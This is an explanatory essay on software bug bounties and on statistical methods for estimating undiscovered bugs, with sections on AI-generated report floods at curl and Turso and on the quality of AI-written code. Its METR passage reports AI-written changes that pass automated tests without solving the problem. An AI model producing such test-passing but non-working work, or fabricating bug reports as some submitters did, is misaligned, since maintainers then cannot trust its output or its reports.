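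Raising rewards until nobody sells to attackers probably wouldn't work. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* points out that buyers who want to exploit flaws can outspend those who want to fix them. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability at six-figure prices and hand them to the companies concerned. He acknowledged that this works only if vulnerabilities are scarce, and they don't seem to be, given how many AI tools found in 2026.

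Selling an exploit also carries risks that reporting it doesn't. Ozment argues that a criminal who cares only about money should prefer a reward to an attack that pays the same but might lead to prison. The legal risk is small for most game exploits, so the developer can't count on it to deter sales.

### Players who work for credit or curiosity

Many people look for bugs without payment, but there are limits to what they will do for thanks. Knowledge Problem's *Auction Seeks to Provide Competitive Prices for the Discovery of Network Goods* quotes the researcher Dino Dai Zovi as saying that not everyone would spend 20 to 40 hours looking for vulnerabilities to receive "a little thank-you note" from Microsoft.

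Games have an advantage over Microsoft's products here, because trying to break a game can be fun. Curious players will also examine parts of the game that no reward covers. But they choose which parts, and few will spend an afternoon testing the save menu. A player who wants admiration has to show the exploit to somebody, and so is less likely to keep it secret. The audience may well be other players, though, and then the developer learns of the exploit at the same time as everyone else.

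For more than fifty years, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books. The first person to find an error in certain books receives credit for $2.56, or one "hexadecimal dollar", at the fictional Bank of San Serriffe (Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7*, 2026). That is too little to pay for an hour of careful reading, so the honour must be most of the attraction.

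In *Moratorium*, a notice posted on his website in November 2026, Knuth (2026) wrote that language models had made readers so productive that reports were arriving much faster than he could read them. Any sent after November 25 would have to wait until he had updated the relevant book's public error list. A random sample showed that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. Many readers were presumably using the same tools and finding the same real errors, and Knuth didn't complain that they were inventing any.

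### What cheap AI-written reports did to bounties

Bounties used to depend on reports being hard to write. A convincing report took hours, so few people wrote one without a real bug, though many weak reports still arrived. By October 2024, curl's maintainers had judged that 65.3% of the reports to its bounty did not describe bugs at all. They then had to handle a rapid increase in the number of reports.

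Between 2019 and mid-2025 the curl programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had considered it a success. But he reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that July that only about 5% of the year's submissions had been genuine. About 20% were "AI slop", plausible-looking text about problems that didn't exist. Three or four people examined every report for half an hour to three hours each, so each report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. With one genuine vulnerability in every twenty reports, the team worked 30 to 240 hours to find each one.

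curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Its notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

Reports to Bugcrowd, a bounty company whose customers include OpenAI, also surged in March, more than quadrupling over three weeks. Most were false, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times article. HackerOne fared better, as its submissions rose 76% in the year to March while the share describing real vulnerabilities stayed at about 25%. The number of real ones must therefore have risen by about three quarters too.

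In May, Turso, a company rewriting the SQLite database, ended its $1,000 bounty for any bug that corrupted data. The bounty had worked very well for most of a year. Five people earned rewards, and the company later hired one of them, who had used language models to find places that its automated tests didn't reach. Then, according to Costa's *The Wonders of AI*, maintainers spent days doing little except closing worthless submissions. One person wrote garbage into a database file by hand and reported that the file was corrupt. Another added a bug to Turso's source code and reported it. Costa estimates that such a submission takes perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer.

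### After the slop

AI reports to curl soon improved. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem by April 2026, and 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

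| Period | Reward money | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | No | Seven | One |
| Late October 2026 | No | About ten a day | Thirteen awaiting announcement |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | No | 45 in one email | Five (11%) |

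When somebody asked Stenberg what curl had done to bring about the improvement, he replied, posting as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty probably still played some part. Turso was receiving absurd reports in May, when curl, which no longer paid, was mostly receiving good ones. But the projects differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle the question, and HackerOne's steady 25% shows that paid programmes don't have to collapse.

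Good reports created a new problem for maintainers, who can dismiss nonsense quickly but have to think about a plausible claim. In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says each issue takes hours to days of work and better reports take longer. Many reports are duplicates from people running the same tools.

curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The backlog he feared didn't appear when they reopened, with seven reports in the first week of August (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*). By late October there were about ten a day (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). The project then moved all reports of low or medium severity into public view, so that outsiders could help assess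 them. In Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes this as a survival strategy.

The November scan is the clearest evidence that AI reports had come to describe mostly real problems but greatly overstate their severity. Anthropic runs a free-standing service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws, and curl had asked to join. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities. curl's maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, found that three weren't bugs, and rejected one as completely wrong because its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but only five of those were vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, adds that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into.

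If agents can find dozens of real but trivial bugs overnight at almost no cost, a developer gets little for a flat fee per bug. The developer should instead pay testers to identify the few bugs that will ruin the game, because that skill is scarcer.

### Deposits, reputation and working reproductions

A deposit makes worthless reports expensive. The reporter pays a small sum, gets it back if the report is valid and loses it if not. Ignoring the cost of writing the report, submitting pays when

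chance that the report is valid × reward > chance that it isn't × deposit

With a $1,000 reward and a $20 deposit, testers profit on average if more than 2% of their reports are valid. That would deter people who make up reports, but not someone whose agent is right 5% of the time. With a $50 reward, the same deposit would discourage anyone who is less than 29% sure a report is valid, including many honest playtesters. A $5 deposit lowers that threshold to 9%.

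Schechter's scheme included a submission charge to cover the cost of checking reports. Stenberg considered a fee in 2025 and agreed that it would slow the flood of reports, but thought it hostile for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it, either. Maiti points out in *AI slop killed the open-source bug bounty* that a deposit also shuts out newcomers without a payment card. A developer who keeps the deposits has a motive to reject reports, so it would be better to give forfeited deposits to charity and refund those for duplicates and honest mistakes.

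Reputation limits are easier to run but also easier to evade. HackerOne lowers a user's standing for bad reports, but Stenberg found this a weak deterrent because a new user can open another account the following week. Turso automatically closed submissions that seemed to come from bots. The bots then opened new complaints asking for a manual review, and similar submissions appeared under other names. Maiti describes a stricter idea, requiring people to get a small code change accepted before they can report anything for money. Maillart and colleagues found that programmes most need to recruit new people, and all these limits make that harder.

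Since October, curl has allowed each contributor only two open code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. The limit gives people a reason to send their best work first, and nobody has to guess who is a bot. A similar limit on bug reports would suit a bounty that pays per bug.

Requiring a working reproduction seems the most natural remedy, and Schechter's scheme also required one. Turso went further by making people extend its testing software to demonstrate the bug. This kept the standard high for months but didn't stop the flood, because people could produce a demonstration by tampering with the program or the data. curl's experience is more encouraging. Producing a good reproduction used to be complicated for reporters, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that it now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproduction therefore no longer shows that a person made an effort,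 but it still helps to show that the behaviour is real.

The developer has to run each reported exploit on an untouched copy of the program. For a game, the tester could submit a recording of button presses, and a script could replay it on the official version and reject anything that doesn't reach the claimed result. This takes almost no effort per report and stops the tricks that Costa describes. Agents can help sort the reports that pass, although Maiti warns that people will then tailor their reports to the sorting model.

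After trying several filters, Costa concluded that a project has to either close itself to outside contributors or stop paying, and Turso wanted to stay open. The maker of a small game usually has less reason to open testing to strangers, and can pay ten invited testers without running into most of these problems.

### Who gains from a low bug count

Developers, managers and vendors also have reasons to manipulate bug counts. A freelancer who delivers an AI-written application gains if nobody finds its bugs before the client pays. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping the number of open bugs low gains if testers report fewer of them. The company that sells the coding agent would also like a low count, while a company that sells bug-finding tools would like a high one.

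The easiest way for a company to keep its bug count low is not to look for bugs. In Ozment's story, the company with the rising reward finds and fixes four more vulnerabilities after release. A competitor that has offered no reward then advertises that nobody has found any in its own product, and the first company's sales plummet. The first company responds by paying an intermediary to offer $100 for a flaw in the competitor's product, and somebody soon claims it. This works because the security of the two products can now be compared by price, with a flaw costing at least $250 in the first company's product and at most $100 in the competitor's.

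Developers can also cheat the hunters directly by claiming that somebody else has already reported a bug, or by playing down its severity to pay less. Schechter proposed a trusted third party who receives the reports, ranks them and makes sure that the developer pays. That arrangement is elaborate for a card game, but a public list of dated reports would prevent most false claims of duplication.

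Even an honest count of vulnerabilities depends on who decides what to include. In 2026 curl raised its requirements for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability, so some reports that would once have counted are now recorded as ordinary bugs. Stenberg announced the change and the project assesses these reports in public, so outsiders can account for it when they compare counts. A company that quietly did the same could report fewer vulnerabilities without fixing anything.

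Developers can most easily avoid paying for exploits, because they can always say that a trick was intended. If the request for the card game never defined a visit to the shop, the developer can respond to a report of the map trick by deciding that opening the map ends the visit, and pay nothing. Announcing the targets before testing begins makes that harder. For example, the developer could offer $200 to the first person who removes two cards between one fight and the next.

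## How can one estimate the bugs that testers have not found?

Developers can estimate how many bugs testers missed by looking at the bugs they found, especially how often different testers found the same bug. These estimates are rough, and they are usually too low when some bugs are much harder to find than others.

### Rare bugs and large audiences

Suppose a bug appears in one session of play out of every 10,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 test sessions is

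1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the testers will probably miss it. If players then play 100,000 sessions in the first weeks after release, they will run into it about ten times.

One such bug may do little harm, but a program can contain many. If a game has 200 of them, 1,000 test sessions will reveal about 19, and the other 181 will together affect about 1.8% of sessions after release. According to *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software*, each error that remains in a piece of software is unlikely to cause a failure, but together they often cause a significant number of failures.

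Exploit hunters can find bugs sooner than these odds suggest because they don't play normally. Perhaps one ordinary session in 10,000 includes the map trick that gets around the card shop's removal limit. A hunter who suspects that the limit is weak may try the trick within the first hour.

Hunters' results are also a poor guide to ordinary use. If five hunters find 14 exploits in a day, the developer still doesn't know whether players will run into them weekly or never. If the hunters find nothing, the game may still crash on slow phones, which they weren't testing. The same limit applies to fuzzing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen, and warns that the results hold only for the inputs a particular fuzzer can generate.

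A developer therefore has to decide whether to estimate the exploits a determined person could still find or the failures ordinary users will run into. Four simple methods help with different parts of the estimate.

| Method | What testers record | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Which bugs each team found | The total number of bugs |
| Seeding | How many planted bugs they found | The share of all bugs found |
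| Good-Turing | How many bugs appeared in only one session | New bugs in the next session |
| Rule of three | How many sessions passed without a failure | An upper limit on the failure rate |

### Comparing what two teams found

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If half of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about half of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in large programs.

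Suppose team A finds 30 bugs and team B finds 24, with 12 in common. Team A found half of team B's bugs. If it also found half of all the bugs, there must be about 60:

total ≈ bugs found by A × bugs found by B ÷ bugs found by both = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different bugs, so about 18 remain.

A few more or fewer matches change the estimate a lot, so somebody has to decide carefully whether two reports describe the same bug. With 15 bugs in common, the estimate would be 48 in total, with 9 still unfound. With 9 in common, it would be 80, with 35 still unfound. The map and deck-list versions of the shop trick, for example, should count as a match if they share a cause.

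The method assumes that the program doesn't change, that the teams work independently, and that every bug is equally easy to find. Teams that swap tips or use the same AI model will find more of the same bugs, which makes the estimate too low. Knuth's readers likewise sent in the same errors once they had similar tools. If one team tests mostly fights and the other mostly shops, they will find few of the same bugs and the estimate will be too high.

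Bugs are never equally easy to find, and this can ruin the estimate. Suppose a game has 20 easy bugs, which each team finds with a probability of 0.9, and 80 hard ones, which each team finds with a probability of 0.1. On average:

- Each team finds 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 26 bugs.
- Both teams find 20 × 0.81 + 80 × 0.01 = 17 of the same bugs.
- The estimated total is 26 × 26 ÷ 17, or about 40.

The teams have found 35 different bugs, so the developer concludes that about five remain, but the actual number is 65. A third team of the same ability would bring the number found to about 42, which is more than the estimated total of about 40.

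The estimate fails because a bug that team A has found is probably easy to find, so team B is likely to find it too. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses similar reasoning to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

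More teams help. Böhme describes an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao that doesn't assume bugs are equally easy to find. It gives a lower bound on the number missed, based on the bugs that only one team found and those that exactly two teams found. For a small number of teams, the formula is

bugs missed ≥ (teams − 1) ÷ teams × (found by one team)² ÷ (2 × found by two teams)

With two teams, the formula still gives a total of about 40 in the example above. Four such teams would find about 47.5 bugs on average, with 23.4 found by only one team and 4.9 by exactly two. The formula adds about 42 missing bugs, for a total of about 90, much closer to the true 100. This fits the advice in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) that capture-recapture needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates.

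*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies related estimators to crowdtesting reports, treating each successive batch of reports as a catch. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch. The estimated total is 24 bugs, because finding so many bugs in only one batch suggests that many others haven't been found yet.

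Paying only the first finder of each bug distorts the data for all these estimators, because later finders have little reason to report it. In the 60-bug example, suppose team B doesn't report six of the 12 bugs that both teams found. Team B now appears to have found 18 bugs, six of them shared with team A, and the estimate rises to 30 × 18 ÷ 6 = 90. If team B reports no duplicates, the formula divides by zero.

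### Planting bugs to measure the testers

Another way to estimate the total, called seeding, is to plant bugs and see how many the testers find. If they find 60% of the planted bugs, perhaps they have also found about 60% of the real ones.

BugGym, Riot Games' test with planted bugs, provides suitable numbers. GPT-6 Astra found 31 of the 48 planted bugs and 11 that nobody had planted. If it was equally good at finding both kinds, the game has

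11 ÷ (31 ÷ 48) ≈ 17

unplanned bugs, of which Astra missed about six. Maniar and Banatt don't make this estimate, and they treat the true number of unplanned bugs as unknown.

Their results still allow a rough check, because four models tested the same game and each gives its own estimate.

| Model | Planted bugs found, of 48 | Unplanned bugs found | Estimated unplanned bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 3 | 7 |
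| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 10 | 15 |

Luna's estimate must be too low, since Astra alone found 11 unplanned bugs. If there are 17, Luna should have found about seven, judging by the share of planted bugs it found. The other three estimates agree fairly well, but this only weakly supports the method because all three models may be missing the same hard bugs.

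In BugGym, each planted bug was present in only one of a model's 96 trials, while an unplanned fault in the shared game world, such as a place where characters get stuck, could turn up in many. Those extra chances may have led the agents to find a larger share of such faults than of the planted bugs, which would make the estimates too high.

The more common danger is that planted bugs are too easy to find. Someone who plants a bug has to think of it first, and may choose an obvious one, such as putting a key behind a wall. Suppose testers find 80% of the planted bugs but only 40% of the natural ones. If they find 20 natural bugs, the developer will estimate that there are 25 in total when there are really 50.

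Real bugs from similar programs make better seeds, but only those that somebody caught can be used. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs that had apparently escaped testing with an equal number caught before release, from open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. The escaped bugs were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. In the C and C++ projects, they also took longer to fix and needed more complicated changes.

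The researchers sorted the bugs automatically, partly from the wording of reports, so some are probably in the wrong group. A game that an agent wrote overnight also has no old code. But the study does suggest that a developer should seed some bugs that escaped an earlier round of testing, not only ones that testers caught quickly.

### What bugs seen only once can tell a developer

Suppose a developer has records of 200 sessions, including every bug that appeared in each one, and 14 of those bugs appeared in only one session. The next session should then reveal about

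14 ÷ 200 = 0.07

new bugs, or one new bug every 14 sessions.

To see why, imagine that one of the 200 sessions, picked at random, came last. A bug in that session would have been new only if it appeared in no other session. There are 14 such bugs across the 200 sessions, an average of 0.07 per session. The next session should turn up about as many new bugs on average, provided that people play the same way and the program hasn't changed.

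This is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It is useful before a release because it gives more weight to bugs that people are likely to encounter. If the developer fixes every known bug without causing new ones, players will run into the remaining bugs about 7,000 times in the next 100,000 sessions. One can't tell from the estimate whether these encounters will come from seven bugs that each affect 1% of sessions or 700 that each affect 0.01%.

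Fourteen is also a small count. It could easily have been 10 or 18 by chance, which would have given an estimate of 0.05 or 0.09.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the method on data from beta testing, in which people use a program before its general release. The estimate is an upper bound on the risk to users only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative upper bound. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%. But the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in only 57% of runs, so it is better treated as a best guess than as a safe limit.

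The simulation also counts only encounters with bugs, so it estimates the chance that the next *encounter* involves an unseen bug. To estimate the risk per session, a developer also has to count the sessions without bugs, which filed reports usually omit. Reports also leave out most duplicates, because users tend not to report a bug that is already listed. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend automatically recording how many users each bug affects.

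### How well Good-Turing works on real programs

The best tests of Good-Turing on real software used fuzzers, because a computer can run millions of inputs and then millions more to check the prediction. These tests mostly count newly reached code or new paths through a program, which are far more common than new bugs.

Böhme ran a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing went on. Early estimates could be far off. After 12 hours on the image library libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and Chao's formula, which is designed to give a lower bound, implied a total of about 6,370. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably too high by almost a thousand paths.

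Good-Turing can also overestimate badly when discoveries come in groups. A test that enters a new part of a program reaches many new lines at once, and Good-Turing counts each line separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) instead counts the tests that reached at least one piece of code that no other test reached. In one run on the font library FreeType, 425 pieces of code had appeared in only one test after 24 hours, but those pieces came from 59 tests. When the researchers ran as many tests again as in those 24 hours, 58 of the new tests reached new code.

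Across eight programs, this change reduced the typical error to about a fifth of its previous size. It also improved decisions about when to stop testing. For the database program SQLite, the chance that another test would reach new code fell to one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The improved estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, but the Good-Turing estimate was still above it after 24 hours in all 20 runs.

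The same correction works for playtests. If the 14 bugs seen only once came from nine of the 200 sessions, because some sessions revealed several, the chance that the next session will reveal a new bug is about 9 ÷ 200, or 4.5%.

Predicting bugs from newly reached code was much less successful. On four programs with real bugs, the Good-Turing estimate of the risk was off by factors of roughly 120 to 3,600 on average, and the improved estimate by factors of roughly 40 to 350. Both were too high because most new code doesn't contain a bug that the fuzzer can detect. A developer who counts bugs directly avoids this problem but has far fewer observations.

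These estimates all assume that the testing method stays the same, but many fuzzers adapt as they run by saving inputs that reached new code. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work in which existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk for such fuzzers. Lee and Böhme tried an estimator that uses only data collected since the fuzzer last saved a new input. On every program, its estimates were on average at least 100 times too low.

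Exploit hunters also learn from what they find. A hunter who discovers that leaving the shop resets its limit will try the same trick at the campfire, so earlier sessions are a poor guide to what the next one will reveal. Good-Turing estimation therefore works better on records of ordinary play. For hunters, comparing what separate people found and counting how many planted exploits they caught is more useful.

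### When nobody has seen a failure

If testers have found no bugs, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is far too optimistic after a short test. The rule of three is more useful in this case. If testers see no failures in *n* representative sessions, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

For 300 sessions the limit is 1%. If 1% of sessions really failed, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row would be

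0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

so a failure rate above 1% would make the clean record unlikely. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. Böhme also mentions Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) as a best guess. After 300 clean sessions, that is about 0.33%.

The sessions have to resemble ordinary use and be independent. Ten friends who play 30 sessions each will keep returning to their favourite cards, so their 300 sessions are weaker evidence than single sessions from 300 strangers. People also have to notice the failures. If the shop silently overcharges a player by two coins and nobody checks the total, the session will appear bug-free.

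Testers would need about 30,000 sessions without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000 sessions. AI agents could play that many, but the result would apply only to the way agents play, and their commands may bypass faulty code.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied how often faults in large software systems caused problems. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults before they trouble a customer comes from the fairly small number that cause problems often, which people find early in a program's life. Fixes can also introduce new errors, so he thought a typical customer would do better to leave most faults found later alone until they caused trouble.

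A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of play, on average, appears about once every 44 million hours. In a popular game played for a million hours a week, players would encounter it about once every ten months, while a small test team would almost certainly never see it. A thousand such faults would cause about 23 failures a week.

Adams's result makes a simple bug count a poor measure of reliability, because removing the rarest third of the faults would hardly change what most users experience. Exploits can be an exception, because a trick that ordinary players almost never find by accident may quickly become common if one of them posts it online.

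Testing also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

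Even a perfect record proves little about very low failure rates. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate

chance of surviving another *s* hours = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Testers would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years, before they could give it even a 50% chance of lasting another billion. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 114 years.

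Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, can raise confidence, but by less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, and nothing else is known, the chance it will succeed on the next is 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%. This estimate assumes the new project is similar to the old ones. An AI agent's good record is weaker evidence if it comes from an earlier model or from smaller programs.

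In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw more promise in proofs for small, well-understood problems, and machine-checked proofs have since become much more practical. Their paper's calculations about testing haven't changed, because they depend only on how long people have watched the program run.

A card game doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. If the developer can accept a failure in 1% of sessions, a few hundred well-chosen sessions are enough to check whether the game meets that limit.

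### Deciding when to stop

Many teams decide when to stop testing by how long it has been since they found a new bug, which is an unreliable guide. Twelve hours into Böhme's fuzzing of libjpeg-turbo, the fuzzer had found no new path for 18 minutes, although the Good-Turing estimate implied a new one about every minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found one just 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate implied a wait of about 15 minutes. A tester relying on the time since the last discovery might have stopped at 12 hours and continued at 24, the opposite of what the estimates suggested.

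A stopping rule based on the rate of discovery is steadier. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. For playtests, a developer can use the cost of finding the next bug. If a session costs $60 and is expected to reveal 0.07 new bugs, each new bug will cost about $857 to find. Testing should continue if the next bug is likely to do more damage than that.

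The developer should choose the rule for when to stop testing before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to stop when testers happen to find few bugs, especially just before a launch. Even with a fixed rule, a developer who checks the estimate after every session is likely to see it fall below the threshold by chance at some point. Checking at set intervals and requiring two estimates in a row below the threshold reduces this risk.

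### A protocol for a small game

A developer could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are suggestions for a small game, and nobody has tested this exact combination.

1. **Freeze the build.** Nobody changes the program until the measurement ends. The developer writes down what counts as a bug, an exploit and a session, and who will settle disputes.

2. **Plant bugs in the hunters' copy.** Someone outside the test teams plants about 40 bugs of varying difficulty, including missing limits and faults that depend on the order of actions. Fewer would save work but make the result vague. If hunters found 12 of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

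3. **Use two separate teams.** Each team has at least two hunters and tests the whole game. The teams don't communicate, and each hunter submits a personal list before talking to teammates. This produces four lists, enough to use Chao's formula as well as the two-team calculation. If the hunters use AI agents, the teams should use different models.

4. **Pay for duplicates.** Hunters earn an hourly wage plus the same sum for each valid bug, even if somebody else has already reported it. The developer tells them this at the start, so that they have no reason to leave out the obvious bugs.

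5. **Record ordinary play separately.** At least 200 people who aren't trying to break the game each play one session on a copy without planted bugs. The game records every session automatically, including the clean ones, and players can flag anything that looks wrong. The developer uses these sessions for the Good-Turing estimate.

6. **Match reports by cause.** Someone who doesn't know which hunter wrote each report traces it to the underlying fault. Planted bugs go into the seeding calculation, and only natural bugs count towards capture-recapture.

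7. **Apply the stopping rule.** For ordinary play, the developer might check after 200 sessions and then after every further 50. Testing stops when fewer than 2% of sessions contain a bug that no other session contained, at two checks in a row. For hunters, it might stop after 40 hours per team if they have found at least 80% of the planted bugs. Otherwise the developer brings in new hunters. If the money runs out first, the developer records the estimates as they stand and doesn't relax the threshold.

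8. **Fix the bugs and test the new build.** Repairs can introduce bugs, and they can also expose old ones. Suppose a crash on the third floor of a dungeon stops 30% of players. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that bugs beyond such a barrier can't affect more people than the barrier does, which is true while the crash remains. But once the developer fixes it, those players will reach the fourth floor for the first time, and the old sessions contain no evidence about what they will find there.

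The new build therefore needs its own ordinary sessions, preferably with new players. If none of 300 sessions fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If one fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

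## How many bugs remain in AI-written software?

There is no single estimate, and very little of the evidence covers the newest models. In open-source projects in the first half of 2025, about 3.7% of code changes by AI agents needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of changes by people. In a security test of small web applications, 83% of the best model's programs worked, but more than half of those had a flaw an attacker could exploit.

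A developer can't estimate the number of bugs in a finished game from either figure, because one is a count of changes and the other of programs with at least one security flaw.

### Five ways to count bugs

Suppose an agent writes the card game in 100 changes that add up to 20,000 lines, and the finished game has 60 bugs. Five common measures would describe it like this:

| Measure | Value for this game | What it leaves out |
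|---|---|---|
| Bugs per thousand lines | 3 | How long the program is |
| Issues per code change | 5, because a review tool flags 500 issues, mostly about style | Whether an issue affects anyone |
| Share of changes that fail | 15%, because all 60 bugs came from 15 changes | How many bugs a bad change contains |
| Security flaws per program | 2 | Bugs that are no use to an attacker |
| Failures in use | 1% of sessions | Bugs that no player has triggered yet |

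Players care most about failures that happen during play, but a new game has no record of them. Researchers mostly count lines and changes because that is easy to automate.

AI-written software can have fewer bugs per line than human-written software and still have more bugs in total if agents write much more code. For example, a programmer who writes 5,000 lines with four bugs per thousand produces 20 bugs, while an agent that writes 40,000 lines in the same time with two bugs per thousand produces 80.

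Whether that is worse depends on what the extra code does. If the agent's program has eight times as many features as the programmer's, it has half as many bugs per feature. If the agent used 40,000 lines to build the same features, it has four times as many bugs per feature.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) ran a static analysis tool on AI-written code and comparable human code. The AI-written code triggered 10.04 alerts per thousand lines and the human code 13.56, although the rates of high-risk alerts were similar. At those rates, an AI-written program more than about 1.35 times as long as a human-written one would trigger more alerts in total, though an alert may be harmless.

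### Changes that pass the tests but not a review

In March 2026, METR reported how often the people who run open-source projects would accept AI-written changes that pass automated tests. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written to address real past problems in those projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

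Maintainers also reject some human-written changes, so METR included 47 that the projects had originally accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

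That figure is much higher than the share with bugs, because maintainers also reject working code. Their main reason for each rejection was that the change didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are bugs. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

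Maintainers may have missed some bugs too, since they had to judge the changes without running the projects' usual checks. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The tasks were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines. An agent that writes a game overnight has far more opportunities to make mistakes, and there is usually no maintainer to catch them.

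### Working applications that an attacker can exploit

Security benchmarks come closer to exploit hunting because they attack the finished program. BaxBench, which Mark Vero and colleagues published in 2025, has models write the server side of small web applications. Each model works from 28 application descriptions and writes every application in 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark runs ordinary tests to check that each application works, then attacks it.

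One attack tries to read files that the application should keep private. The benchmark puts a random string in such a file and sends requests designed to retrieve it. If the string comes back, the flaw is real, and no one has to judge whether a suspicious line of code is dangerous. A failed attempt shows only that this particular attack didn't work.

Experts needed about three hours to prepare each BaxBench application. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write the descriptions, tests and attacks instead, for less than $4 an application. The system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a version of the program with the flaw and fails against a version without it. The researchers checked 71 attacks by hand and found one that was unsound.

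They used the system to build AutoBaxBench, a new set of 40 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Programs that worked | Programs that worked and resisted the attacks | Share of working programs with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 84% | 40% | 52% |
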